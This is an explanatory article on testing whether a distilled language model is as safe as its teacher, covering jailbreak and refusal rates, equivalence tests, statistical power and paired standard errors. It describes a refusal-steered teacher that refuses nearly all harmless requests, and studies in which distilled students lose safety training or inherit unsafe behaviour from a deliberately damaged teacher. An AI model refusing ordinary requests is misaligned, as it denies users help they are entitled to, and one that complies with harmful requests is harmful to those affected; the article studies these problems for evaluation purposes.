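# Testing whether a distilled language model is as safe as its teacher: equivalence tests and the misreading of non-significant differences

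## What does it mean for a distilled model to be as safe as its teacher?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes it as training the student on the teacher's outputs so that it picks up the teacher's knowledge and capabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the method in 2015. Developers of language models now use it mostly to cut running costs, because the student is smaller and cheaper to run than the teacher, and a good student keeps much of the teacher's skill.

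Developers also train large models to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who replaces a teacher with its student will want to know whether the student acquired that training along with the teacher's skills. The claim that a student is as safe as its teacher is hard to support because it means that two quantities are equal, or close enough. Statisticians designed the familiar significance test to show that two quantities differ, and failing to show a difference is much weaker than showing that any difference is small, which is the purpose of equivalence tests. Before running any test, evaluators have to specify which behaviour the claim covers, on which prompts, who labels the answers, and what they will compare the student's results with.

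### Two ways to copy a model

The simpler form of distillation uses only the teacher's answers. The developer collects prompts, records the teacher's replies, and fine-tunes the student on the pairs, adjusting its weights to make those replies more probable. This works even when the teacher is available only through a paid interface that returns nothing but text.

Probability matching takes more from the teacher. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The developer trains the student to reproduce that whole list. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

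KL = Σ p_T(v) · log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens v, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. It is zero when the two lists agree. Suppose only two opening words are possible, "Sorry" and "Sure", and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1 while the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 · log(1.5) + 0.1 · log(0.25), or about 0.23 with natural logarithms, and training pushes that number down.

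Large developers combine the two. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a pipeline for six small models. Each model first trains on recorded teacher answers. It then writes its own answers, and training on these brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) adopts the same pipeline for models that also handle images. The Qwen3 developers wanted the small models to reason well and to switch between long deliberation and quick replies. Their benchmarks for the finished models cover knowledge, instruction-following, writing, mathematics, coding and languages, but don't test whether a model refuses harmful requests.

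Neither form guarantees that refusals carry over, because the formula measures the mismatch only on the training prompts. If those prompts are algebra problems and cooking questions, the teacher refuses none of them, and the student can match it perfectly without seeing a refusal during distillation. How the student then responds to a request for a bomb recipe depends on what it had learned earlier and how much the new training changed that.

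The teacher's safety may also come from a stage of training that the student skips. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, describe this difference between DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its students. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by example), using a reward model built from 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. The students trained on about 800,000 samples of R1's output, without reinforcement learning, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found no documented safety training for them.

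What those students did absorb looks partly superficial. Yamaguchi and colleagues took opening sentences from one student's written reasoning and made the model continue from each one 15 times. On a request about identity theft, the student refused every time when its reasoning began by noting that "someone is asking me" how to do it, but complied when it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" do it. A second student of the same teacher, built on a different model family, responded to these openings in much the same way, possibly because both students inherited the habit from the teacher.

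A student can also pick up behaviour from its teacher that nobody put in the training data. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) damaged a teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, by altering its internal activations so that it refused less. They then trained a student only on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts. The damaged teacher fulfilled 92 of 100 harmful requests, and its student fulfilled 60. A student of the undamaged teacher, trained on answers to the same harmless prompts, fulfilled 6. Neither safety nor a lack of it necessarily transfers from teacher to student, so the student's own safety has to be measured.

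### Refusals, jailbreaks and the judge

Most of the evidence consists of rates. The refusal rate is the share of a stated set of prompts that a model declines to answer. On harmless prompts it is called the over-refusal rate, and lower is better. The jailbreak rate, which papers usually call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils when they are presented with a stated attack. An attack is any method of getting round a refusal, such as role-play or translation into a language that safety training covered poorly. In many benchmarks, the attack is just the bare request.

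Each response is labeled by a judge, which can be a person, a rule, or most often another language model working from written definitions. The wording of those definitions decides hard cases. In Li, An and colleagues (2026), *SafeSteer*, the language-model judge is instructed to count a response as a refusal if it declines outright, sends the user to a professional without addressing the question, or lectures on ethics without giving a usable answer. A real answer with caveats does not count. *SafeSteer* also uses a cruder judge that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" and "unethical". On one model, the phrase search gave a refusal rate of 94.9%, compared with 96.5% from the language-model judge. Some judging mistakes can make two models look more alike than they are.

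A model can refuse less often without doing more harm. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 refused 67.6% of the risky questions in a Chinese-language benchmark and gave a harmful answer to none. A student could refuse fewer questions than this teacher and still give no harmful answers, so a claim of equal safety must specify whether it compares refusal rates or rates of harmful answers.

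A claim that a distilled model is as safe as its teacher must also specify which prompts it covers. A benchmark gives a rate for its own prompts, but a developer wants to know the rate over the requests people will really send, including those nobody has written yet. Part of the gap between these two rates is due to chance. A different sample of a hundred prompts would give a somewhat different count. Many models also sample tokens randomly, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found prompts that the same model refused on some runs and answered on others. Statistical methods can estimate the size of this chance error.

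A benchmark made of the wrong kind of prompt can miss harmful behavior. DeepSeek-R1 gave no harmful answers in Chinese, but Zhang and colleagues note that it failed to block any of 50 English prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, in a test by the Cisco subsidiary Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania. One of its students, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answered harmfully on 3% of the Chinese questions, but *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a figure of 79.75% for it on HarmBench before any added safety training.

 

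These tests use different languages, prompts and judges, so their figures are not directly comparable. A jailbreak rate depends on the test set-up as well as the model, so a teacher and a student can be compared only under the same set-up.

### What a significance test asks

Among the undamaged models of Konig and colleagues, the Qwen2.5 teacher fulfilled 4 of 100 harmful requests and its student fulfilled 6. The student may be less safe, or the difference may be due to sampling chance.

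A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that the data could overturn. Here the null hypothesis is that the two models have the same long-run jailbreak rate. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The textbook calculation, which treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, gives a p-value of about 0.52, so two models with identical rates would differ by two or more points in roughly half of such experiments. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and 0.52 is far above that. The p-value is not the probability that the models are equally safe, because the calculation assumes they are.

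A confidence interval is more informative. It is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. Konig and colleagues report an interval from 2.8% to 12.5% for the student's own rate. For the difference between student and teacher, the simple approximation behind the p-value gives an interval of roughly −4 to +8 percentage points. The data are therefore consistent with a student that is a little safer than its teacher or a good deal less safe.

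Power is the probability that a test reaches its positive conclusion when that conclusion is true. For a significance test, the positive conclusion is that a difference exists. If the student's true rate were 8%, twice the teacher's 4%, a test with 100 prompts per model would detect the difference only about one time in five.

### How far the rates move

Distillation often changes these rates by much more than two points, but published studies measure the change against different baselines. Some compare the student with its starting checkpoint, the model it was before distillation, which shows the effect of the training. Others compare it with the teacher, which shows what changes for users when the student replaces the teacher. A rate can rise relative to one baseline and fall relative to the other.

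Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, chose as students small Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models that already refused harmful requests well. Each student's teacher was a larger model from the same family. They distilled on about 11,000 harmless instructions, giving equal weight to reference answers and to the teacher's probabilities. They varied only the prompt template, the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and measured jailbreak rates on four benchmarks.

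With the chat markers in the training data, every rate rose, by between 1.5 and 35.3 points. The largest increase was for the Gemma student on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, where the rate went from 16.0% to 51.4%. Without the markers, most changes were close to zero, although the Llama student's rate still rose by 17.6 points on HarmBench. In the Gemma student, the direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless prompts stayed almost the same after training without markers (a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original) but changed much more after training with them (0.53).

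Distillation may not be fully responsible for the loss of safety. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, with no teacher involved, raised the Gemma student's SORRY-Bench rate slightly more than distillation did, to 53.2%. The results also depend on the format of the test prompts. On HarmBench, the Llama student trained without markers scored 17.6 points worse than its starting checkpoint when the test prompts included the markers, and 2.1 points better when they did not.

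All of these changes are relative to the starting checkpoint. Comparing the student with its teacher can give different results depending on the version of the teacher, as some teacher rates in an appendix show. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model used as teacher had a SORRY-Bench rate of 12.1% as released and 46.4% after fine-tuning with the chat markers. The distilled student is 39 points worse than the released model but only 5 points worse than the fine-tuned one. On HarmBench, the student's 19.6% is worse than the released teacher's 14.1% but better than the fine-tuned teacher's 24.5%. A claim of parity with the teacher should therefore specify which version it refers to.

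A student can become less safe even when it is trained on its teacher's refusals rather than on harmless data. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and fine-tuned three students on its replies. They then tested the students on 3,150 different prompts and used GPT-4o to sort the responses into safe, unsafe and invalid (garbled or irrelevant). All three students became easier to jailbreak in the main run. Jailbreak success rates rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B.

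Repeated runs with different random seeds confirmed the increases in jailbreak rate for Gemma and Qwen. The change in Llama's jailbreak rate was small and not significant (p ≈ 0.73), but Llama's share of safe responses fell significantly, and invalid responses replaced them. A model's behaviour can therefore change even when its jailbreak rate barely does.

The researchers attribute part of the damage to the teacher's style. By an automated count, a third of o1-mini's replies were "boundary" cases, which discuss a sensitive topic carefully instead of plainly refusing. When the researchers removed these replies from the training data, the jailbreak rates were 5.9% for Llama, 4.0% for Qwen and 12.0% for Gemma. Llama and Qwen were then safer than their starting checkpoints, but their rates were still above o1-mini's 3.1% on the same prompts. Distillation clearly helped Llama, but on these figures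 its jailbreak rate is nearly double its teacher's.

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested six DeepSeek-R1 students in Chinese against the models they took to be the starting checkpoints. On average, the students did worse on two measures and better on a third. The refusal rate fell from 60.7% to 59.4%, and the share of responsible answers, which also offer constructive guidance, fell from 55.6% to 50.7%, but harmful answers also fell, from 5.6% to 3.1%. Four students gave fewer harmful answers than their starting checkpoints, while the other two gave some where their checkpoints had given none.

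The teacher's scores come from the same team's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek-R1, which refused 67.6% of the risky questions and answered none harmfully. All six students refused less often than R1 and answered harmfully more often. The comparison with R1 reverses on a separate multiple-choice task that tests whether a model recognises risky content. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 82.1% on it, well above R1's 71.4% but below its checkpoint's 87.7%.

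Some of the counts are tiny. That student's harmful-answer rate of 0.86% amounts to 4 answers out of 463, the total that fits the published percentages, although *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), the benchmark's own paper, lists 563 risky questions. The "before" models may also be the wrong ones for two of the students. The Chinese team used instruction-tuned versions throughout, but Yamaguchi and colleagues report that these two students started from the plain Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If Yamaguchi and colleagues are right, the comparison for those two mixes the effect of distillation with the effect of instruction tuning that the students never had.

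| Study | Student | Measure | Starting checkpoint | After distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budathoki and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, chat markers | Jailbreak rate, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 12.1% (as released) |
| Budathoki and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, chat markers | Jailbreak rate, HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 8.7% (as released) |
| Zhang and colleagues, multilingual | Gemma-2-2B | Jailbreak rate | 5.0% | 21.6% | 3.1% |
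| Zhang and colleagues, multilingual | Llama-3-8B, boundary cases removed | Jailbreak rate | 12.5% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Chinese | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Harmful answers | 15.8% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Chinese | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Harmful answers | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

### Is the teacher the right yardstick?

A developer who plans to replace the teacher with the distilled model should naturally compare the two, because users are accustomed to the teacher's behaviour and will be affected by any change. The starting checkpoint may never have been deployed. But the teacher's own rates of unsafe behaviour may be too high, in which case a distilled model could match them and still be unsafe.

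The teacher can be too low a standard for safety. In Konig and colleagues' study, the damaged Qwen teacher fulfilled 92% of harmful requests and its student 60%. The student would pass a non-inferiority test despite fulfilling most harmful requests, because the test requires only that it not be worse than the teacher by more than an agreed amount.

A teacher can also refuse far too much, as the one in *SafeSteer* does. Li and colleagues made this teacher from the student's own original model, rather than a larger one, by adding a vector that pushes towards refusal to its activations at every token. The resulting teacher's average jailbreak rate across seven safety benchmarks was at most 0.07%. But it also refused between 95% and 100% of 805 harmless instructions, depending on the underlying model, which made it useless as an assistant. One version declined to say who Larry Page is, and another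 warned that cleaning a showerhead could harm the user's health.

The researchers wanted the student to refuse harmful prompts as the teacher did without also refusing harmless ones, so they trained it on just 100 harmful prompts and matched the teacher's probabilities only on 50 tokens associated with refusing. The four students refused between 1.2% and 4.0% of the harmless instructions, close to the original models' 1.4% to 2.2%. But their jailbreak rates did not all fall much. Qwen3-4B's fell from 2.9% to 0.9%, while Llama-3-8B's fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%, still far from its teacher's 0%.

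These students would all fail a test of equal over-refusal by more than 90 points, but the method was meant to produce that difference. A jailbreak comparison alone would have the opposite fault, because a model that refuses everything would match this teacher best. A claim of parity therefore needs both harmful and harmless prompts. It also needs to report the teacher's own rates next to the differences, so that readers can see whether the teacher was worth matching.

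## Why is a non-significant difference not evidence of equal safety?

A p-value above 0.05 means the test did not reject the null hypothesis that student and teacher have the same true rate. That can happen because the rates are equal or because there were too few prompts to detect a difference, and the p-value does not distinguish between the two. A developer who reads "not significant" as "equally safe" is reporting equality as a result when the test only assumed it.

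Medical statisticians have complained for decades about non-significant differences being read as evidence of no difference. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial that compared the drug octreotide with a procedure called sclerotherapy for bleeding from swollen veins. A sample-size calculation had called for 1,800 patients, but the trial had 100. If the difference that the researchers considered worth finding had existed, they had a 5% chance of a significant result, which is no better than the usual false-alarm rate when there is no difference. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

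The same misreading can hide a real effect for years. Altman and Bland report that only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks had reached significance. Together, the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%, but the non-significant results had long delayed recognition of the main drug's value.

### Two students and 100 prompts

The results from Konig and colleagues show how little a small safety test can rule out. They tested models on 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. The undamaged Qwen2.5 teacher fulfilled 4 requests and its student fulfilled 6. The undamaged Llama-2 teacher fulfilled 1 and its student fulfilled 2.

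The Qwen pair's p-value of 0.52 is far from significant, but the 90% confidence interval for the difference, which is the one used in an equivalence test, runs from about −3 to +7 percentage points. At the upper end, the student would fulfil 11% of harmful requests, nearly three times the teacher's 4%.

Suppose distillation raised the true jailbreak rate from 4% to 9%. With 100 prompts per model, the test would miss the increase about 70% of the time. A non-significant difference would therefore be likely even though the student's jailbreak rate was more than twice its teacher's.

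Konig and colleagues did not claim that these students were equivalent to their teachers. They called the increases "minor baseline drift" from fine-tuning and listed the uncertainty from using only 100 prompts as a limitation. If anything, they read slightly too much into the counts, since a difference between 4 and 6 does not establish a drift either. They needed these students mainly as a baseline for the students of damaged teachers, and some of those differences were large enough to detect easily with 100 prompts, such as 60 jailbreaks against 6.

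### Fewer prompts make the claim easier

The chance of missing the rise from 4% to 9% depends heavily on the number of prompts.

| Prompts per model | Chance of "no significant difference" when the true rates are 4% and 9% |
|---|---|
| 50 | over 80% |
| 100 | 70% |
| 200 | 47% |
| 400 | 18% |
| 1,000 | under 1% |

A developer can therefore make a finding of no significant difference more likely by testing fewer prompts. With only three prompts per model, no difference can be significant at the usual 0.05 level. Even if the teacher refused all three and the student fulfilled all three, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, would give a p-value of 0.10.

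Public benchmarks can be too small to detect differences in rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that the statistical power to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate is 14.9% for XSTest, 18.7% for HarmBench and 22.6% for AdvBench. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

Developers use this kind of reasoning in their safety documents, though these examples compare successive models rather than students with teachers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that the model performs "on par" with GPT-5.4 Thinking on difficult safety prompts, and that the regressions in most categories are not statistically significant. Its table shows the safety score for extremism falling from 1.000 to 0.925. OpenAI had also described GPT-5.4 Thinking as generally on par with GPT-5.2, although the score for violence fell from 0.909 to 0.831.

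Whether a fall from 1.000 to 0.925 could be due to chance depends on the number of prompts. With 40 prompts per model, the fall would mean 3 failures against none, and Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.24. With 200, it would mean 15 against none, with a p-value far below 0.001. The phrase "for most categories" does not make clear whether extremism is one of them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise notes that a regression on hateful image prompts is not statistically significant. Its change log has a more careful statement about a different set of tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

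With enough data, by contrast, even a difference too small to matter becomes statistically significant, so a developer who tests thoroughly may have to report a significant difference where a careless one reports none. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, used an equivalence test instead because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would count as different from chance.

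### Overlapping intervals, large p-values and observed power

Researchers sometimes claim that two models don't differ because their confidence intervals overlap. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) compares small models, distilled to detect unsafe text, with their larger teachers. On adversarial examples, a student scored 0.618 and the smaller teacher 0.598 on macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy. The intervals overlapped, and the paper concludes that the difference "falls inside sampling noise". The intervals also partly overlapped on ordinary examples, but the paper says that the teachers lead on those.

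Two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, so overlap is a poor guide. If the Qwen rates of 4% and 6% came from 1,000 prompts per model, the 95% intervals would be roughly 2.8% to 5.2% for the teacher and 4.5% to 7.5% for the student. These overlap, but the p-value for the difference would be 0.04. The chance errors in the two rates partly cancel, so the margin of error for the difference is smaller than the sum of the two separate margins.

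A large p-value isn't evidence of equal safety either. For the Llama-2 pair, with 1 jailbreak against 2, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 1, the highest possible, because three jailbreaks can't be split more evenly between two models. But the 95% interval that Konig and colleagues report for the student's rate alone runs from 0.6% to 7.0%, so the two models' true rates could still differ.

After a non-significant result, some researchers calculate the test's "observed power", which is how often the test would reach significance if the true difference equaled the one they observed. If this power is high, they take the result as support for equality. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 scientific journals that recommended some form of power calculation after the experiment.

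Their objection is that observed power contains no new information, because the p-value determines it completely. For a one-sided test of a normally distributed estimate,

observed power = 1 − Φ(z_α − z),

where z is the observed difference divided by its standard error, z_α is the value it must exceed for significance, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A result exactly on the threshold has z = z_α and an observed power of 50%. A non-significant result has a smaller z, so its observed power is below 50%. The combination that was supposed to support equality, high observed power and no significance, cannot occur in this test.

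Comparing two non-significant results by their observed power leads to absurd conclusions. The Qwen result, 4 jailbreaks against 6, has an observed power of about 10%. If the student had fulfilled 10 requests instead of 6, the p-value would be about 0.09, still not significant, and the observed power would be about 39%. Judged by observed power, 4 against 10 would be better evidence of equal safety than 4 against 6, even though the difference is larger. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

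A more appealing approach is to calculate power for a difference that would matter in practice, instead of the observed one. The 30% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 9% is an example. Power this low is a good reason to distrust a non-significant result from 100 prompts, but even with high power, such a result would not be enough to show equal safety.

In Hoenig and Heisey's example, an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255 just misses significance, and its 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The data do not rule out a true value of 4, because 4 lies inside the interval. Yet a reader using the power argument would dismiss 4 as implausible, because the test would have had a 97% chance of reaching significance if the true value were 4.

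The power argument also makes it harder to show that two nearly equal models are nearly equal as the data become more precise, when better data should make it easier. The argument requires a non-significant result, and the more precise the estimate, the smaller the observed difference must be to remain non-significant.

Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that Hoenig and Heisey's criticism of power calculated after a study has a limited scope, and that such calculations can reveal when a body of research has more significant results than its studies could plausibly have produced. But it accepts the criticism for a single non-significant result, which is the case that matters here. In one of its examples, the uncertainty in the observed effect means that the study's true power could be anything from 6% to 99%.

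### When a non-significant result is informative

Some non-significant results are good evidence that two models are nearly equal. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 prompts on each model, and the teacher fulfils 400 and the student 418. The p-value is about 0.52, the same as for the Qwen pair, but the 90% interval for the difference now runs from about −0.3 to +0.6 percentage points, which rules out a 5-point rise.

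| Result | p-value | 90% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 jailbreaks in 100 prompts each | 0.52 | −3 to +7 points |
| 400 and 418 jailbreaks in 10,000 prompts each | 0.52 | −0.3 to +0.6 points |

The confidence interval from the larger test is good evidence that the models' rates on such prompts are close. Altman and Bland advise readers to look for an estimate of the effect's size instead of just a p-value. Hoenig and Heisey describe the interval as the set of values that the data have not refuted. If these values are all close to zero, one can be fairly confident that the true difference is small, whether or not zero is among them. A significant difference of half a point may be acceptable, while a non-significant one that could be as large as seven points may not be.

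### A good test for degradation

Significance tests are the right tool for finding out whether a model has become worse. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents one for models modified to make them cheaper to run, mostly by quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The test compares the modified model with the original on the same benchmark questions, marking each answer right or wrong. The paper's benchmarks measure accuracy, but the method works equally well with the labels "safe" and "jailbroken".

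Only the discordant questions matter, those that one model gets right and the other wrong. Let b be the number that only the original gets right, and c the number that only the changed model gets right. With N questions in all, the drop in accuracy is (b − c)/N. If the models are equally accurate, each discordant question is as likely to favour one as the other, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads:

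p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c,

where C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to get k heads. With ten discordant questions, eight of them against the changed model, p = (45 + 10 + 1)/1024, or about 0.055.

The method is a version of Quinn McNemar's 1947 test. McNemar compared (b − c)²/(b + c) with an approximate reference distribution and looked for differences in either direction. Kübler and colleagues use the exact coin-toss probabilities and look only for losses, which makes the test more sensitive to losses.

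Comparing the models question by question can reveal a loss that comparing their average scores hides. Storing an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's working memory in 8-bit numbers lowered its accuracy on 25,282 questions from 42.43% to 41.65%. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval for the drop of about −0.1 to +1.6 points, which is not significant. But the original model alone was right on 1,241 questions and the changed model alone on 1,042, and an exact test on those questions gives a p-value of about 0.00002. A developer could therefore get "no significant difference" by choosing a weak analysis, as well as by using few prompts.

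The researchers also checked for false alarms by making changes that should not matter, such as running the same model again or on other hardware. Tiny rounding errors changed whether 1.3% to 2.8% of the answers were correct, but these changes went in both directions and the test flagged none of the runs. On one benchmark, switching hardware alone raised the score by half a point, so a rule that flags any score change above a small fixed size could easily flag a harmless one.

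The study detected real losses even when they were small. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same 8-bit memory, 453 of 20,282 questions were discordant against the changed model and 395 were discordant in its favour, a drop of 0.29 percentage points (p = 0.025). The study's one distilled model, a Llama from which engineers had first removed part of the network, lost 2.59 points overall, with a p-value of effectively zero.

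Pooling all the questions can hide a loss confined to one benchmark. In another version of the 8-billion-parameter model, the overall drop was 0.11 points and not significant (p = 0.21). On the science benchmark GPQA, however, 17 discordant questions went against the changed model and 4 in its favour. Kübler and colleagues also use two tests that combine the benchmarks in other ways, and both gave p-values below 0.02 for this model. A distilled model could likewise match its teacher's overall jailbreak rate but do worse on one type of harm.

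Questions on which the models agree add nothing to the test, so the researchers suggest removing those whose results are unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Removing these almost halved the work and kept most of the questions on which the models differed. However, the accuracy drop in percentage points is larger on the shortened benchmark, so it doesn't describe the drop on the full one.

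### What it means when the test finds nothing

Kübler and colleagues' test did not flag another version of the 70-billion-parameter model, which used 8-bit numbers for much of its computation. Its accuracy fell by 0.20 points, with 346 discordant questions against it and 306 in its favour (p = 0.063). The 90% interval for the drop runs from roughly 0 to 0.4 points, so the model may have lost no accuracy, or it may have lost more than the version that the test flagged. Kübler and colleagues say that a model that barely passes might still be slightly worse, and they report the standard error of each difference so that readers can judge.

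The evidence for equality is stronger for an 8-bit version of the smaller model. It scored 0.04 points higher than the original, and the 90% interval excludes a drop of more than about 0.3 points. Many developers would call a drop that small negligible, but they need the interval and a threshold for what counts as negligible to make that judgement, and the test result doesn't provide either.

On a small safety benchmark, the same test may have almost no chance of detecting a difference. It needs at least five discordant prompts to reach a p-value below 0.05, even if the student does worse on all of them. Konig and colleagues' summary counts do not show which requests each model fulfilled, but for the Qwen pair every possibility gives a p-value far above 0.05. If the student fulfilled all 4 requests that the teacher fulfilled and 2 more, there are two discordant prompts and the p-value is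 0.25. If the two models fulfilled entirely different requests, the p-value is 0.38.

If the teacher and the distilled model have the same outcome on every prompt, a McNemar test returns the same answer whether the developer ran ten prompts or ten thousand. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) makes the general point that McNemar tests, including the version by Kübler and colleagues, can detect a difference but do not certify equivalence when they fail to detect one, and that with a small enough evaluation they cannot detect any difference.

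Hoenig and Heisey trace the problem to the choice of null hypothesis, which sets the burden of proof. In an ordinary test, the null hypothesis is that the student is as safe as its teacher, so a developer benefits from collecting little data because a real difference is then harder to detect. They argue that in public health and regulation it is often more important to avoid wrongly concluding that no difference exists. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is therefore that the difference is large enough to matter, and the developer has to collect enough data to reject it.

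## What is the standard error of the difference between two models' rates?

The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into the measured difference between the two models' rates. A developer needs it to show that a student is nearly as safe as its teacher. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimated difference, and a 95% interval extends 1.96. A developer who overestimates the standard error will pay for more prompts than necessary, but if the estimate is too small, a student that is clearly less safe than its teacher can pass an equivalence test.

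The usual starting point for language models is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which adapts standard formulas from other experimental sciences. Miller pointed out that most developers published benchmark scores without error bars. He treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions, so the standard error measures how much the score would vary from one draw to the next.

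In an invented example used throughout, a developer gives the same 1,000 harmful prompts to a teacher and its student, once each, and a judge labels every response.

| | Teacher jailbroken | Teacher not jailbroken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student jailbroken | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Student not jailbroken | 15 | 940 | 955 |
| Total | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |

The teacher's jailbreak rate is 3.5% and the student's is 4.5%, so the difference is 1.0 percentage point.

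### Different prompts for each model

Suppose first that the two models had answered separate sets of 1,000 prompts. Score each response 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, and let p be the model's true rate. With probability p, the score is 1 − p above its average, and with probability 1 − p, it is p below. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

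Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The chance errors in two separate samples have nothing to do with each other, so the variances of the two rates add up. They add even though the developer subtracts one rate from the other, because an unlucky draw for the teacher moves the difference just as much as an unlucky draw for the student. The standard error is the square root of the total:

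SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

With rates of 3.5% and 4.5% and 1,000 prompts each, this is √(0.000033775 + 0.000042975), or 0.88 percentage points.

### The same prompts for both models

In the example, both models answered the same prompts, so the developer can compare them prompt by prompt. Let D be the student's score minus the teacher's on one prompt. D is +1 if only the student was jailbroken, −1 if only the teacher was, and 0 if both had the same outcome. If D is +1 on b prompts and −1 on c prompts, its average over all n prompts is (b − c)/n, which is the difference between the two rates.

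The square of D is 1 on every discordant prompt and 0 on all others, so its average is (b + c)/n. A variance equals the average square minus the square of the average, which gives

SE = √( (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ) / √n.

Here b is 25 and c is 15. The expression under the first root is 0.040 − 0.0001 = 0.0399, so the standard error is 0.63 points instead of 0.88. Miller's version divides by n − 1 rather than n to compute the variance, which makes no visible difference with 1,000 prompts.

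The 960 prompts on which the models agree affect the standard error only by counting toward n. The standard error would be the same whether both models refused them all or both fulfilled them all.

The error is smaller because the two rates tend to rise and fall together. If the draw happens to include many effective attacks, both models will look worse than they are, and subtracting one rate from the other removes most of that bad luck. Statisticians measure this shared movement by the covariance, and the general rule for a difference is

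Var(student − teacher) = Var(student) + Var(teacher) − 2 · Cov(student, teacher).

For scores of 0 and 1, the covariance is the share of prompts that jailbreak both models minus the product of the two rates. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, we would expect about 1.6 of the 1,000 prompts to jailbreak both. In the example, 20 do, so the covariance is 0.020 − 0.045 · 0.035 = 0.018425. The variance per prompt is 0.042975 + 0.033775 − 2 · 0.018425 = 0.0399, the same as before.

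How much pairing helps depends on how many prompts jailbreak both models. The table below varies that number and holds the rates at 3.5% and 4.5%.

| Both models | Only student | Only teacher | Paired standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | 0 | 0.31 points |
| 20 | 25 | 15 | 0.63 points |
| 0 | 45 | 35 | 0.89 points |

In the last row, no attack worked on both models, so the covariance is slightly negative and the paired error is a little larger than the independent one. This would be unusual for a teacher and its student.

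Pairing usually reduces the standard error considerably. Kübler and colleagues calculate that the independent formula makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large when two versions of a model each answer about half the questions correctly and disagree on a tenth of them. In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, pairing reduced the number of questions needed for an equivalence test by a factor of 4.2 overall, and by factors of 2.3 to 14.7 on individual benchmarks.

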